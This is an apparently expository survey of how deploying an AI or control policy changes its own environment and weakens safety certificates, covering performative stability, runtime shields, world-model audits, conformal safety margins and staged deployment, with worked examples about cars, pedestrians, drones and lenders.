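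A car that always chooses manoeuvre 1 meets drivers who make manoeuvre 1 unsafe, so it never gets across. The best policy tosses a coin at each junction and gets across both with probability ¼. No mixture of policies can beat that, because each policy drawn from the mixture faces its own worst-case environment. But a rival policy can do better in the environments that the mixture produces. Of two rivals, one that always chooses 1 and another that always chooses 2, at least one is right in half of those environments, so it earns at least 4.05, while the mixture earns at most 2.03. Every mixture is therefore at least 2 short of stability. With a single junction, a car that tosses a coin gets across half the time and no rival does better, so the difficulty appears only when decisions follow one another.

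Mandal proposes a weaker goal called local stability, which compares a mixture only with small changes to its policies. Suppose the car's policies are all close to a coin toss, and each manoeuvre is the safe one half the time. Choosing manoeuvre 1 with probability ½ + δ at both junctions then raises the chance of crossing from ¼ to ¼ + δ². For small δ the gain is negligible, so the mixture is locally stable, although δ = ½ would double the chance of crossing.

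Local stability needs no assumption about how the environment responds. Mandal's method raises the probability of each action in proportion to an exponential of its estimated value, weighted by how often the policy visits the state. It then draws at random from all the policies it has deployed. The shortfall from local stability shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of deployments. With two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, up to about 6,900 deployments are needed to get the shortfall below 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible reward.

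Full stability is possible, up to a remaining gap, if deployment can change the transition probabilities only within a limited range ε_P, even if the response is abrupt within that range. The gap is guaranteed to be at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, which for γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01 is 9 out of a possible reward of 10. Mandal calls a gap unavoidable, but the lower limit he proves is only about 0.011 in this case. That limit applies only to learners with limited data, up to about 8,300 trial runs when there are 20 actions. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from negligible to nearly the whole reward.

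### Several learners in one world

A firm's model usually shares its environment with other firms' models. Suppose each of several navigation apps publishes a forecast θ, the outcome is 1 minus 0.4 times the sum of all the forecasts, and every app retrains on that outcome. If the apps start with the same forecast, each round multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by −0.4 times the number of apps. The forecasts converge with one app or two, where the multipliers are −0.4 and −0.8, but diverge with three, where the multiplier is −1.2. No app could discover this divergence by testing its own model while the others kept their forecasts fixed, because each app converges under those conditions.

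Farina and Perdomo cite the condition that the squares of the apps' ρ values add up to less than 1. It gives the same answer if ρ measures each app's sensitivity to all the forecasts together, since the sum is then 0.64 for two apps and 1.44 for three. Mandal reports that Narang and colleagues (2023) and Piliouras and Yu (2023) also need a limit on joint sensitivity to guarantee convergence, along with a convexity-type condition on the game between the learners.

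Without such conditions, the learners may not even settle into a cycle. Mandal notes that when several agents keep responding to one another, the result is often discontinuous and chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible. Suppose T is the traffic on a road as a share of its capacity. After each rush hour, every app adds 0.9 × T × (1 − T) to T, which removes drivers when the road is over capacity. With one app, traffic rises smoothly to capacity. With two, it overshoots and then settles. With three, the rule is a version of the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. After eight rounds, the road is 85% full if T started at 0.50 and 56% full if it started at 0.51.

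Mandal extends his results to this setting. If every player runs his method independently, a random draw from their joint history is locally stable for each of them, whatever the environment does and however many players there are. The number of rounds needed depends on the largest number of actions any one player has, not on the number of combinations of actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

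Full stability is harder to reach, even when the environment does not respond to anyone. If the second player in the junction example is another driver, who chooses which manoeuvre is safe and wins whatever the car loses, the same gap appears although the rules of the environment are fixed. Mandal recovers an approximate form of full stability for potential games, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. These games can describe players whose interests are broadly aligned, but not the contest at the junction.

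## What is a safety certificate worth once deployment changes the environment?

Engineers who certify a self-driving car work with an environment model M, which they usually fit to traffic records from before the car arrived. Their certificate establishes that

policy π is safe in M.

On the road, the car meets the environment that its own deployment produces, which Mandal and colleagues write as M(π). Other road users need to know that

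policy π is safe in M(π).

In the policy-dependent environments of the previous section, M(π) differs from M. Even a correct proof about M supports a conclusion about M(π) only if the engineers can also limit how much the two environments differ.

### Where the assumption enters

A shield is a program that checks an agent's actions at runtime and replaces any it cannot prove safe. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build shields for a train that must stop before a point set by the network's scheduler. The train may accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterwards. The shield overrides every unsafe choice, so the proof covers any policy the agent might learn.

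The proof does not cover any environment, however. The theorem applies only to a "compatible" one, which has to meet three conditions:

- Every transition that can really happen is one that the shield's model allows.
- Each unknown in the model has a fixed true value, or is a fixed function of the state. The slope of the track, for example, depends only on the train's position.
- Measurements have the error distribution that the model assumes.

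In a compatible environment, a train that starts in a safe state stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The designer sets ε, the maximum allowed probability of failure, in advance, for example at one in a million.

Some reactions to deployment are compatible with the shield's model, because the model specifies which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. If a car had such a shield, other drivers could cut in ten times as often without weakening the guarantee, as long as they cut in no closer than the model allows. If even one driver cut in closer, the theorem would no longer apply.

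These adaptive shields start with cautious bounds on the unknowns and tighten them whenever measurements justify it, but never loosen them. That is sound for a railway track, because its slope stays the same. Suppose a car's shield begins by assuming that drivers may cut in as close as 5 metres ahead, and months of data raise this to 10 metres. If drivers then learn that the car always yields and start cutting in at 7 metres, the shield will still assume 10 metres.

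Feng and colleagues guard against another kind of feedback by not letting the agent choose which measurements to count after seeing their values, since it could then pick the favourable ones. This rule keeps the agent from biasing the estimate, but the quantity being estimated still has to stay fixed.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a broader programme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The paper's definition requires the world model to include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter for safety. Meeting this definition therefore requires safety in M(π), and the difficulty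 is building a model that describes M(π) correctly.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of drivers reacting to autonomous cars to argue against relying on tests alone. If a car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. But human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, which could invalidate the assessment. The paper concludes that strong guarantees need a model. But the same objection applies to a model fitted to drivers who had never encountered the car.

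### How much safety can a small shift cost?

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Suppose that for every state and action, the distribution of the next state in M(π) is within a distance δ of the one in M. The extra harm over H steps then has a simple limit:

1. Imagine running the policy in both environments side by side, from the same starting state and with the same random choices.
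2. As long as the two runs agree, it is possible to draw their next states so that they differ with probability at most δ.
3. Over H steps, the chance that the runs ever differ is therefore at most Hδ.
4. If they never differ, harm occurs in both or in neither.

So

harm in M(π) ≤ harm in M + Hδ

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, use the same side-by-side argument to compare a learned world model with the real world.

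Suppose the certificate limits the chance of harm to 1% over 100 steps, and δ is 0.001. The bound is then 11%. It is nearly tight, because an extra hazard of 0.001 at every step would raise the chance of harm to 1 − 0.99 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 10.4%. In a similar formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, a policy proven safe over n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step.

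| Shift per step, δ | Steps, H | Bound on harm | Harm with a constant extra hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 11% | 10.4% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | none (the formula exceeds 100%) | 63.6% |

A shift of 0.001 matters so much because the certified hazard is so small. A 1% chance of harm over 100 steps is about 0.0001 per step, so the shift can make the hazard eleven times as large. The longer the agent runs, the smaller the shift must be to keep the added harm within a given limit. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. Keeping the added harm below 1% for that hour would require δ to be below about one in 3.6 million.

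The bound assumes the worst case, in which every change in the environment leads to harm. Zhu and colleagues prove an exact formula for the difference in a policy's total reward between two environments. It adds up the prediction errors at the states the policy visits, weighting each error by its effect on later reward. If drivers change their habits only on roads that the car never uses, the certificate is as strong as before. In one of their examples, the model is wrong about a detail of every next state, so the total variation distance is 1, yet it predicts every policy's reward exactly. A small δ therefore limits the harm, but there may be little or no harm even when δ is large.

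### How far is the policy from the data?

The size of δ depends on how different the new policy is from π₀, the policy in use when engineers collected their data:

δ ≤ ε × distance(π, π₀)

Here ε is the environment's sensitivity, and the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any action in any state. Mandal and colleagues assume a similar rule to prove that retraining converges, but they measure the change in the transition probabilities by the square root of the sum of squared differences. Converting this to total variation can multiply it by up to half the square root of the number of states, which is 50 for 10,000 states. A sensitivity that is small in their measure may therefore be large in total variation.

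Suppose ε is 0.01 and engineers collected their data with cars that yielded in half of all encounters. If the new policy yields 60% of the time, the distance is 0.1 and δ is at most 0.001, which gives the 11% bound above. If the new policy always yields, δ could be as high as 0.005, and the bound rises to 51%. No one has measured ε for a real fleet.

A new policy can also weaken a certificate when the environment doesn't change in response, because the policy may reach states where nobody has checked the model. Zhu and colleagues bound this effect for a model checked only on the old policy's data. Over 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, changing the action probabilities by 0.001 in every state raises their bound on the model's error by about 172, which is more than the maximum total reward of 100. Auditing the model on every state and action removes this problem, but not the problem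 of the environment changing in response to the policy.

The distance formula also doesn't account for fleet size. A pilot with 20 cars uses the same policy as a fleet of 20,000, so the distance between them is zero. But drivers who rarely meet the cars have little reason to learn how they behave, so the pilot's data may be of little use in predicting how drivers will respond to the full fleet.

### Why not certify again after each deployment?

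Engineers could deploy the policy, collect new data, certify a new policy against those data and repeat. Each certificate would apply to the environment that the previous policy produced. This is repeated retraining with a safety requirement in place of a loss, and the deployed policy can be unsafe in every round even as the process converges.

Suppose a car keeps a gap of r seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Drivers tend to cut in when the gap is long, and the car then needs a longer gap to be safe. Let T(r) be the gap the car needs once drivers have adapted to a gap of r. A gap of r is safe only if r is at least T(r). After each round, the engineers measure T(r) and deploy it as the next gap. The numbers in the table are invented. The first two cases use T(r) = 0.5 + 0.4r. In the third, longer gaps make drivers calmer, and T(r) = 1.2 − 0.4r.

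| Round | Gap rises from 0.5: deployed / needed | Gap falls from 1.2: deployed / needed | Calmer drivers: deployed / needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.7, unsafe | 1.2 / 0.98, safe | 0.5 / 1.0, unsafe |
| 2 | 0.7 / 0.78, unsafe | 0.98 / 0.892, safe | 1.0 / 0.8, safe |
| 3 | 0.78 / 0.812, unsafe | 0.892 / 0.857, safe | 0.8 / 0.88, unsafe |
| 4 | 0.812 / 0.825, unsafe | 0.857 / 0.843, safe | 0.88 / 0.848, safe |
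| Limit | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.857 |

In the first case, the engineers always deploy the gap required by the last round's data. It is always too short because drivers respond to the longer gap by cutting in more. The shortfall shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08 to 0.032 seconds but never reaches zero. If the engineers start with a gap longer than necessary, every round is safe. With calmer drivers, safe and unsafe rounds alternate.

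Whether repeated certification converges is a separate question from whether a safe gap exists. If T(r) = 1.2 − 1.5r, repeated certification overshoots by more each time and never converges, yet any gap of 0.48 seconds or more is safe. If T(r) = 0.5 + 1.1r, no gap is safe, because each extra second of gap changes drivers' behavior so that the car needs 1.1 seconds more. Repeated certification would then produce certificates that are correct for the data behind them, but every deployment would be unsafe.

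A certificate that has settled is self-consistent, but the policy it certifies, like any stable policy, may not be the best one. Suppose drivers see a car that keeps a gap below 0.6 seconds as assertive and leave it alone, so it needs a gap of only 0.4 seconds. If the gap is longer, they cut in and the car needs 1.0 seconds. Gaps of 0.4 and 1.0 seconds are then both stable and safe. Engineers who cautiously start at 1.2 seconds move to 1.0 and stay there. Their data suggest that 0.4 would be dangerous, which is true as long as drivers expect the longer gap.

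Slow adaptation can also hide the problem during a trial. In the first case, the car needs a gap of 0.5 seconds in traffic that has not yet adapted. Suppose the engineers add a little and deploy 0.55. Once drivers fully adapt to that gap, the car will need 0.72 seconds. If they move a tenth of the remaining way each week, the car needs 0.522 seconds after one week, 0.542 after two and 0.560 after three. A two-week trial would therefore find the car safe, even though its gap would be too short by the end of the third week.

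### What can an audit of the world model prove?

Zhu and colleagues ask when an agent should act on the predictions of a learned world model. Their paper, which was under review in September 2026, is about total reward rather than harm, so they call a decision "harmful" if it lowers the reward.

They first prove that an agent's operating record may not reveal why it did badly. In their example, an agent has three possible actions and a world model that predicts failure for all of them. Its planner considers only two and, because they look equally bad, picks a default, which fails as predicted. The fault may lie with the model, if the other action the planner considered would have succeeded, or with the planner, if the action it left out would have succeeded. Running the agent longer can't settle this because it never tries either of those actions, so a model can match the entire operating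 record and still be wrong about every action the policy doesn't take.

The proposed remedy is to let the agent switch from its usual behaviour to a new one only if the predicted gain exceeds a proven limit on the model's error plus an allowance for error in estimating the gain. This rule provably keeps the expected reward from falling, provided the error limits hold, including when the agent plans again after every step.

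In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, accepting every change with a predicted gain did harm in 5.1% of 11,520 cases, compared with 0.3% under the rule. The rule also raised success rates on three benchmarks in which language models call software tools. The benchmark tests used statistical calibration without the full audit, so they show that the rule was useful but do not test the strongest guarantee.

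That guarantee comes from sampling every combination of state and action in the real world. One audit supports any number of later decisions, even ones the agent chooses after seeing the results. In one calculation, 200 decisions needed 664 real samples with a shared audit and 350,400 with a fresh audit for each decision. But the theorem holds only for a "stationary" task, whose transition probabilities stay the same. If each accepted change altered the environment, the agent could not simply reuse the audit and would lose much of this saving in samples.

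Zhu and colleagues allow for limited change by having the agent add β to its error limit if the transition probabilities drift by at most β in total variation. Over ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10, and an error limit of 0.01 requires a predicted gain above 0.9. A drift of 0.01 raises that threshold to 1.8. The same calculation applies when the environment reacts to the agent, if both the old and the new policy produce environments within β of the one audited. The value of β has to be established separately, and Zhu and colleagues state that unbounded drift requires new evidence.

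A fresh audit would be hard to carry out in M(π) because it requires trying actions that π rarely takes while other drivers still respond as they do to π. A few test cars could do this, but if many cars took those actions, other drivers would start responding to the test.

The calibrated version of the rule estimates the model's error from past decisions and assumes that future decisions will be statistically similar. Zhu and colleagues say that changing the model, the agent's usual behaviour or the way it proposes new behaviours changes the population for which the calibration holds. A deployment that alters the requests an agent receives could have the same effect. The calibration also limits harmful acceptances as a share of all requests rather than of accepted changes. If that limit is 5% and the agent accepts one request in ten, up to half of the accepted changes could be harmful.

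### Does a worst-case model already cover the response?

Designers can avoid predicting how people will respond by proving that a policy is safe for every response within stated limits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and understandably. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the policy against all of them. If the set includes every way that drivers might respond to the car, the proof covers M(π), and there is no loss to calculate.

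This argument is correct, but the proof becomes less useful as the set grows. Feng and colleagues note that a shield with only a conservative model may make a system overly cautious, as their train example shows. A train moving at speed v and braking at rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 450 metres on level track. If the shield must assume a downhill slope that cancels half of the braking, it must allow 900 metres, even where the track is level.

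For a car, the most cautious model would allow for any driver cutting in at any distance, but then no moving car could be proven safe. Designers therefore have to set a minimum distance, such as 5 metres, and they would normally take it from records of drivers who had not yet met the car. Whether M(π) lies within the set remains an empirical question. Caution may also provoke some of the behaviour it guards against, as when longer gaps lead more drivers to cut in.

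In response to the worry that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would itself show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports this argument by proving that engineers can extract a model of the environment from any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

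However, the proof by Richens and colleagues assumes an environment whose transition probabilities do not change over time, so it does not show that the extracted model would predict how people respond to a new policy. The extracted model can also be inaccurate about rare events, which a safety certificate mostly depends on. For an agent that does as well as possible on all goals with up to 100 successive parts, the theorem allows the estimate of a 0.001 probability to be off by about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself.

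Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The operator can then check them after deployment. If one assumption is that nobody cuts in closer than 5 metres, the operator can search the car's logs for closer cases. A single one would show that the certificate no longer applies, possibly before anyone is hurt. If there are none, the operator learns only that drivers have stayed within the limit so far.

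## Which guarantees can survive the agent's own effect on its environment?

In the previous section's example, repeated certification kept producing gaps that were too short because engineers set each new gap from traffic that had adapted to the old one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) fix this in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. They start with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a safety margin, and add an allowance for how far the next policy could change people's behaviour.

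### From past errors to a margin

Suppose a car predicts that each pedestrian will walk straight along the pavement. Engineers drive it past 99 pedestrians, record the furthest that each one strays from the predicted path, and use the 90th smallest of these errors as a margin. If the next pedestrian behaves like the others, their error is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it stays within the margin with probability at least 90%. A car that keeps a safe distance from every path within the margin is therefore safe in at least 90% of encounters.

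This argument needs no model of how pedestrians walk, and it works even with a bad predictor, because large errors lead to a large margin. But it requires the 100 errors to be exchangeable, meaning equally likely in any order. Engineers use the margin to plan a new route, which may change how pedestrians walk. If it does, the 100th error comes from a different distribution and the ranking argument fails.

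A guarantee can fail completely even if nobody reacts to the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single quantity x that must not fall below zero. Each run starts with x between 0 and 1. In the engineers' model, a positive control input raises x, but in reality it lowers x. The engineers calibrate with a constant input of −0.3, which raises x, so every run is safe. In 90% of runs the model's error stays below 1.34.

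The engineers then design a controller that should keep x above zero even if the model is wrong by 1.34. Because the model has the direction backwards, the controller applies a large positive input to keep x above zero, and x falls below zero in every run. The model's error exceeds 1.34 in every run because it grows with the size of the input, and the calibration runs never used a large one.

### An allowance for the next policy

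The 2025 method works in rounds:

1. The engineers start with a margin so large that they already know the resulting policy is safe.
2. They deploy the policy, record the prediction errors in many runs, and work out the margin q that this policy needed.
3. They set the next margin to q plus an allowance for how much the switch to the next policy could increase the errors.
4. They plan the next policy with that margin and return to step 2.

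Step 3 is circular, because the allowance depends on the next policy, which depends on the next margin. A computer can search for the smallest margin that covers its own allowance, but this means planning many candidate policies in each round. The cheaper way uses a single number κ, the gain, which is the most that the errors can grow per unit change in the margin. It is the product of two sensitivities: how far other people's paths can move per unit change in the car's actions, and how much the car's planned actions change per unit change in the margin. If r is the old margin, the new margin r′ must satisfy

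r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

For κ below 1, the smallest margin that does so is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r

Suppose κ is 0.25, the old margin is 2 and the measured need is 1. The new margin is 1.2, because lowering the margin by 0.8 could add up to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 to the errors, on top of the measured need of 1. If the old margin is 1 and the measured need is 1.5, the new margin is about 1.67, because raising the margin by 0.67 could add up to 0.17 to the errors.

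The second formula requires very large margins as κ approaches 1. With κ = 0.9, the same increase in need, from 1 to 1.5, would require a margin of 6. At κ = 1 or more, each extra unit of margin could create at least one more unit of error, so no larger margin would be enough.

In the previous section's car-following example, κ is 0.4. Where longer gaps led more drivers to cut in, this rule moves the gap from 0.5 seconds directly to 0.833, the value that repeated certification approached but never reached. Where longer gaps made drivers calmer, it moves the gap to 1.33 seconds and then down to 0.857. The first move overshoots because the allowance always assumes that people's reaction will make things worse, but each new gap is safe.

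Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also correct for limited data. With 1,000 runs, a 90% target and 95% confidence, they take the 939th smallest error instead of the 900th. The next policy's margin covers at least 90% of paths unless the errors in the calibration runs were unusually small by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the correction requires at least 150 runs per round for a 90% target, about 15,000 for 99%, and 1.5 million for 99.9%.

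### What the rule assumes

Engineers have to know that the first policy is safe before they have data on how people respond. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with a worst-case margin, large enough for any policy the car might use, and then using data to relax it.

People's responses must also change in proportion to the car's actions, at a rate the engineers can bound. The paper derives such a bound by following a small change in the car's actions through every time step, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of the trip and soon becomes useless. For the pedestrian simulation described below, taking its units as metres and seconds and counting only positions at least 0.8 metres apart, the formula gives a bound of about 190 metres on the shift in the pedestrian's path when the car's velocity changes by 1 metre per second. In a five-second run, the simulated pedestrian's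 path could shift by at most 10 metres.

Engineers can instead estimate the sensitivities by running the car with a range of margins and taking the steepest change they observe. This lowers the confidence level slightly. The extra runs are harmless in a simulation, but on a real street the engineers would have to try small margins before certifying them.

The method's model of people also doesn't cover every kind of policy-induced shift. In the model, a pedestrian responds to the car's position and actions during the encounter, and the pedestrian's private intentions come from the same distribution under every policy. The model covers responses to the car's reputation only if the engineers can also bound them. It doesn't cover people who adapt over months, because each round's data would show a response that was still developing.

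If κ is below 1, the rule keeps every round safe, but the proof that the margins converge requires κ below 1/3. Let r* be the margin that matches the need it creates. When the margin is a distance e from r*, the measured need can differ from r* by κe, and the allowance can add about as much again. The proof divides the sum by 1 − κ, so each round multiplies the distance by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. With κ = 0.25 the multiplier is two thirds, and an error of up to 0.05 in each measured need leaves the margin within 0.2 of r* in the long run.

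### Two simulations

In the first test, a simulated car drives towards a goal past a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at a steady speed but is pushed away from the car, more strongly the closer it gets. The car's predictor deliberately leaves out this reaction. The car must stay at least 0.8 units from the pedestrian. The target is 90% coverage, with 1,000 runs in each round.

With the allowance, the margin shrank from its large starting value and settled near 0.78. The car's costs fell, and coverage stayed at the target. The numerical search and the formula gave almost the same margins.

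With recalibration in every round but no allowance, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the margin dropped to nearly zero, then recovered as the margin stabilised. This is likely because the large starting margin kept the car far away, so the pedestrian hardly reacted and the measured margin needed was small. With a smaller margin, the car came much closer and pushed the pedestrian off the predicted path. Random variation in the pedestrian's path is only about 0.1 by the end of a run, so a margin a few tenths too small fails nearly every time.

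Two rules that calibrated only once also failed, with margins of about 0.54 and coverage near zero. One used data from pedestrians who did not react to the car. The other used data from the first round and kept the allowance, but the allowance could not make up for the outdated data. The car performed better under both rules than under the successful method, so an engineer who looked only at performance would have preferred them.

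These failures concern coverage of the pedestrian's path, not safety. If every path within the margin is safe for the car, good coverage implies safety, but poor coverage does not imply collisions. This simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car, so it can leave the predicted path without being in danger. The collapse in coverage therefore shows that the certificate was invalid, not that the car would have hit anyone.

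In the second test, one drone flew to a goal among five others in a three-dimensional simulator, with 200 calibration runs per round. The margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and to 1.02 by the fifth, and the drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. All four rules avoided every collision, including those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones' training, which had taught them to avoid collisions with everyone, so a change in one drone's policy hardly affected them. The test therefore shows that the method can reduce an overly large margin, but not that the allowance prevents collisions.

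κ was 0.6 in the drone test, outside the range of the convergence theorem, yet the margin still settled. The proof suggests why. The limit of 1/3 comes from rounds in which the margin has to grow. When it shrinks, the multiplier is at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 for κ = 0.6, and this drone's margin started far above what it needed.

### Assuming the worst, or accepting an average

A designer who cannot bound the sensitivity could keep the large starting margin forever. This is the worst-case approach from the previous section, and it covers even abrupt responses if they lie within the assumed set. However, a large margin can reduce performance: in the drone test, the reward was about 40% lower at a margin of 8 metres than at the end. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues criticise methods that guard against all distributions within some distance of the calibration data, because the designer has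 to know that distance exactly.

At the other extreme, a designer can give up guarantees for each round and ask only for good coverage on average over time. A simple version widens the margin by 0.45 after each run in which the pedestrian strayed outside it, and narrows it by 0.05 after every other run. As long as some margin is large enough for every possible response, the margin can't grow or shrink forever, so the widenings and narrowings must balance. That requires nine successes for each failure, or 90% coverage in the long run.

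This argument assumes almost nothing about people, so it holds however they react to the agent. But it guarantees little about the next run. The failures may come close together, and the margin that allowed them shrinks again afterwards. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of guarantee from two others. One comes from reweighting old data to resemble the data from a new policy, and it holds on average over calibration sets. The other comes from repeated calibration that provably converges, but it doesn't cover the rounds before convergence. The paper uses sensitivity bounds, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do, and extends them to groups of agents.

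### Lowering a threshold safely

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar allowance to decisions with an adjustable threshold. For example, a lender might automatically approve applicants whose predicted risk of default is below a cutoff and send the rest to a human reviewer. The loss counts defaults among the automatic approvals. At a cutoff of zero, the lender approves nobody automatically, so the loss is zero. For a fixed set of applicants, raising the cutoff never lowers the loss.

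The lender starts at zero and raises the cutoff in steps. In each step it picks the highest new cutoff for which

loss on the current data + sampling allowance + τ × (change in cutoff) ≤ limit

The constant τ, which the paper calls a "performativity guard", must be at least as large as the true sensitivity of the losses to the cutoff.

Suppose the loss at a cutoff of d is d × (0.5 + d′) when applicants are responding to a cutoff of d′. A higher cutoff makes approval easier to reach, so more of the risky applicants manipulate their features. The limit on the loss is 0.3, and τ is 1. Ignoring sampling error, the successive cutoffs are 0.20, 0.29, 0.33 and 0.34, and the losses after applicants respond are 0.14, 0.23, 0.28 and 0.29. Without the guard, the lender would go directly to a cutoff of 0.6, because the loss on the original applicants would be exactly 0.3, but the loss would rise to 0.66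 after applicants responded.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the loss stays below the limit in every round and ends close to it. Their proof assumes that the loss changes continuously with the threshold. If the data are too limited for the procedure to work, it keeps the safe starting threshold, which protects the lender but may be useless in practice.

A test of the procedure used credit records with simulated responses, in which applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that was enough for approval. Each round had 2,000 applicants, and the limit on the loss was 0.3. The sensitivity was estimated to be at most 1.38, and every τ above that value kept the final loss within the limit. Some smaller values, such as 0.5, also did, so the guard was larger than necessary in this case. A larger τ made the steps smaller and the process longer.

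The bound on sensitivity depends on applicants' scores being spread out, as pupils' scores were in Wisconsin. The lender also has to choose τ before seeing the responses that τ is meant to guard against. Li and colleagues recommend estimating τ from knowledge of the problem.

### Small changes to a safe policy

Another approach limits how far a new policy can depart from one already known to be safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy and an untested policy optimised for performance. They cap how much more often the deployed policy may take an action than the safe policy does, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. As the cap rises, the deployed policy moves from the safe policy to the optimised one. To choose the cap, they reweight the safe policy's records to estimate the loss under each cap, then raise the cap from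 its lowest value until the estimate, plus an allowance for limited data, reaches the chosen limit.

Suppose the safe policy makes a car hold its place in half of all encounters, while the optimised policy does so in 90%. Holding leads to a dangerous situation 4% of the time and yielding 1% of the time, and the limit is 3%. The overall rate is then 2.5% under the safe policy and 3.7% under the optimised one. The method would settle on the car holding its place two thirds of the time, because ⅔ × 4% + ⅓ × 1% is exactly 3%.

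This calculation accounts for the change in the car's behaviour but not for any change in other drivers' behaviour. If they become annoyed by a car that holds its place more often, and the danger of holding rises from 4% to 6%, the true rate is 4.3%. Prinster and colleagues state that they assume a stationary environment and that the method may need recalibration if the mix of situations the agent meets begins to change. Their guarantee therefore holds when the agent's own choices determine what data it collects, but not when the environment changes in response to the agent.

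The experiments match that assumption. In a simulated search for better biological sequences, a language model proposed changes and learned from the results, but its proposals did not affect which sequences were feasible. Without a limit on the share of infeasible proposals, that share soon exceeded 80%. The method kept it near the chosen limit. Loose limits, above 60%, also improved the search, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

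Their guarantee also holds on average over possible calibration sets. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) instead aims to control risk with high probability in every round. It explains that ordinary reweighting can fail over several rounds because each policy depends on past data and also determines future data, so the observations are no longer independent.

A staged deployment can account for how the environment responds to the agent if the designer takes small steps and collects new data after each one. The previous section's bound on extra harm shows how small those steps might have to be. With 100 decisions per trip and a sensitivity of 0.01, limiting the added risk of each release to 1% means changing the probability of any action by at most 0.01. Going from a car that yields half the time to one that always yields would take 50 releases, or about 17 months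 at 36 releases a year. The engineers would have to measure the risk again after each release. Otherwise they could only add up the 1% allowances, which would bound the total added risk at 50%.

### Is the update still an improvement?

The methods so far limit harm. In *When Better Gets Worse*, a preprint from September, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider agents that repeatedly propose changes to their own policies and keep the ones that score better on a test that uses few resources. They ask whether an update that looks like an improvement in the test is still an improvement in the environment it produces. The gain in the test is the difference between the old and new policies' scores, while the gain after deployment is the difference between their values when each policy runs in the environment it produces.

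If the test's error is at most ε for every policy, a predicted gain of more than 2ε is always real. A small average error does not guarantee this. Suppose there are 100 policies with true values spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and the test scores them all correctly except for two neighbours, whose scores it swaps. The average error is only 0.0002, but an agent that always proposes replacing the better of those two with the worse will pass the test and become worse every time. Wang and colleagues therefore measure errors only on the updates that the agent actually proposes.

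One study compared the best update according to the test with the best one after deployment in 90 cases from two simplified poker games and a simulated social dilemma. In 51 cases the two choices did not overlap. In one poker game, 2.5% of the updates that looked good in the test were harmful after opponents had adapted for one step, compared with 51.7% after eight steps. Many updates that later become harmful can therefore pass an evaluation that stops early.

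Because evaluating an update with full adaptation takes a lot of resources, Wang and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing which updates to evaluate. It picks the evaluation expected to improve the final decision most for the resources used. In a driving simulator with eight possible updates and a limit of four evaluations, the average shortfall from the best choice was 0.0055 with the rule and 0.0435 with random selection. The rule clearly helped in one poker game and helped very slightly in the other, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it helped in the social dilemma or a second driving simulator. In an earlier driving experiment with a limit of one evaluation, the rule did worse than random selection.

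All of this evidence comes from simulation, where researchers can observe the world an update would produce without deploying the update. Outside simulation, evaluating an update with full adaptation requires either deploying it or relying on a model of how people will respond. The method also identifies the update with the highest expected reward, which does not certify that the update is safe.

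### When everyone changes at once

Suppose pedestrians walk predictably because cars have always left them plenty of room. While the car's margin is at least 1 metre, a margin of 0.8 metres would be enough. If it falls below 1 metre, they all start stepping out unpredictably, and the car needs 3 metres. As on the drivers' road, no finite sensitivity describes this jump.

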